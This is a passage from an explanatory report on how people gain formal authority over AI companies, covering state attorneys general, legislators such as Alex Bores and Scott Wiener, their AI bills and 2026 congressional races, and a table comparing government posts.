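Voters elect the attorney general in all three states. This is the most direct way popularity becomes formal authority over AI companies, and the winner needs no technical knowledge. The career lawyers who investigate a company and draft the complaint need to understand the subject at least well enough to hire the right experts. They file in the attorney general's name and can lose control of a case if it becomes politically important.

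### What one state legislator can do

A California state senator has one vote out of 40, a far larger share than a US House member has. State legislators also have fewer staff. A member of the New York State Assembly may have only a handful of people to handle constituents, budgets and every bill. Nobody in such an office can spend all year on AI, so a member who understands the subject can write most of an AI bill, and a single aide may handle most of the negotiations.

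Small staffs also make legislators depend more on outsiders. In California, advocacy groups can formally sponsor a bill, and sponsors often help draft it and find witnesses. An expert outside government can therefore have more influence on a state bill than on one in Congress, but so can a company's lobbyist. California, New York and Illinois have full-time legislatures with more staff than most states. One knowledgeable person probably matters even more in other states, although few of them have AI companies important enough to regulate.

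Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, entered the New York State Assembly in January 2023. Less than three years later, he was the main author of a binding law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Congress has more experienced members working on the subject but has passed no comparable law. Bores's skill may account for some of the difference, but a large part comes from the office, because a bill in Albany needs the approval of fewer people.

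In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked a group of experts for recommendations. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that relies mainly on disclosure. Wiener held the same seat both times, but the governor had the decisive power, and Wiener had to change the bill to get it signed.

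### Bores and Wiener run for Congress

Both men ran for the US House in 2026. Bores entered the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors, spent $7.6 million against him. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and that a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic pledged another $3.5 million. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

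The attacks made Bores nationally known. In an article listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), he argued that the result would affect whether other politicians dared to regulate AI. The day after the vote on 23 June, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* described the $27 million fight as a draw. Bores appears to have lost, since few people would call a win a draw. Even a clear defeat would not show that voters disliked his AI law, because he faced several well-known rivals and many other issues affect a Manhattan primary. Both sides also spent so heavily that nobody can tell how he would have done without the money.

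In November, Wiener defeated Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's governing board, for the House seat that former Speaker Nancy Pelosi will leave in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). He had a commanding lead on election night (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). Pelosi, perhaps the best-connected insider in the city, had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*), but Wiener's standing with voters outweighed her support.

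Wiener's AI bills probably explain little of his win. He had held elected office in San Francisco since 2011, and the city's voters knew him mainly for his work on housing and gay rights. His state senate district already covered the whole city, so nearly everyone who could vote for him in November had been his constituent for years. His win is good evidence that a long local career can lead to Congress, even for a politician who has worked to regulate AI companies.

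It is less clear that Wiener gained power over AI policy by moving from Sacramento to Washington. He could write a frontier AI bill in the state legislature and see it become law in one session, whereas he will start in Congress as one of the most junior members of a chamber ten times the size. But Congress can override SB 53, and he will now have a vote on whether it does.

### The governments side by side

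Three governments and two candidates are far too few to estimate anyone's odds of success, but they can disprove claims that allow no exceptions. Leung reached a senior government post without a junior one, so starting early in government is not essential. The British institute has more testers than the EU's evaluation unit but less legal power, so expertise and staff numbers alone do not bring formal authority.

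The comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of the office, because the governments differ in several ways. A British government can usually get its bills through Parliament, which makes legal powers easier to create. The leading AI companies are mostly American, so European officials have to weigh the risk that a company will delay its product or leave the market. A better test would follow testers who moved from a unit without legal powers to one with them and kept the same duties. If companies then acted on their findings more often, most of the increase would be due to the office.

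The times in the table come from the careers described here and from the American promotion timetable. They are not averages, and most people in these jobs never reach a senior post.

| Post | Route in | Time to a senior post | Formal authority | Security of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy analyst | Advertised job or graduate programme | Just under five years to GS-15 at the very fastest | None without a delegation | Good, except in Schedule Policy/Career |
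| British AI Security Institute tester | Open competition or an approved exception | About six months after the launch for Leung, who entered from a company | None now; possibly a minister's powers if the cybersecurity bill passes | Fairly good for permanent civil servants |
| Adviser to the British prime minister | Personal choice of the prime minister | Immediate | None from the advisory role | Very poor |
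| British minister | Usually election to Parliament, then appointment | About two years from election to cabinet meetings for Narayan | Broad, where a statute provides it | Poor |
| EU AI Office official | Open competition; contracts and secondments for others | 27 years for Sioli | Routine decisions, if the Commission delegates them | Very good for career officials; limited terms for others |
| European commissioner | Nomination by a national government and approval by the European Parliament | 17 years from first election for Virkkunen | A vote on fines and orders to companies | Usually a five-year term |
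| State legislator | Election | Under three years from taking office to a signed AI law for Bores | One vote, subject to the governor's veto | Until the next election |
| State attorney general | Election in California, New York and Illinois | Usually a long legal or political career | Can sue AI companies for penalties | Usually a four-year term |
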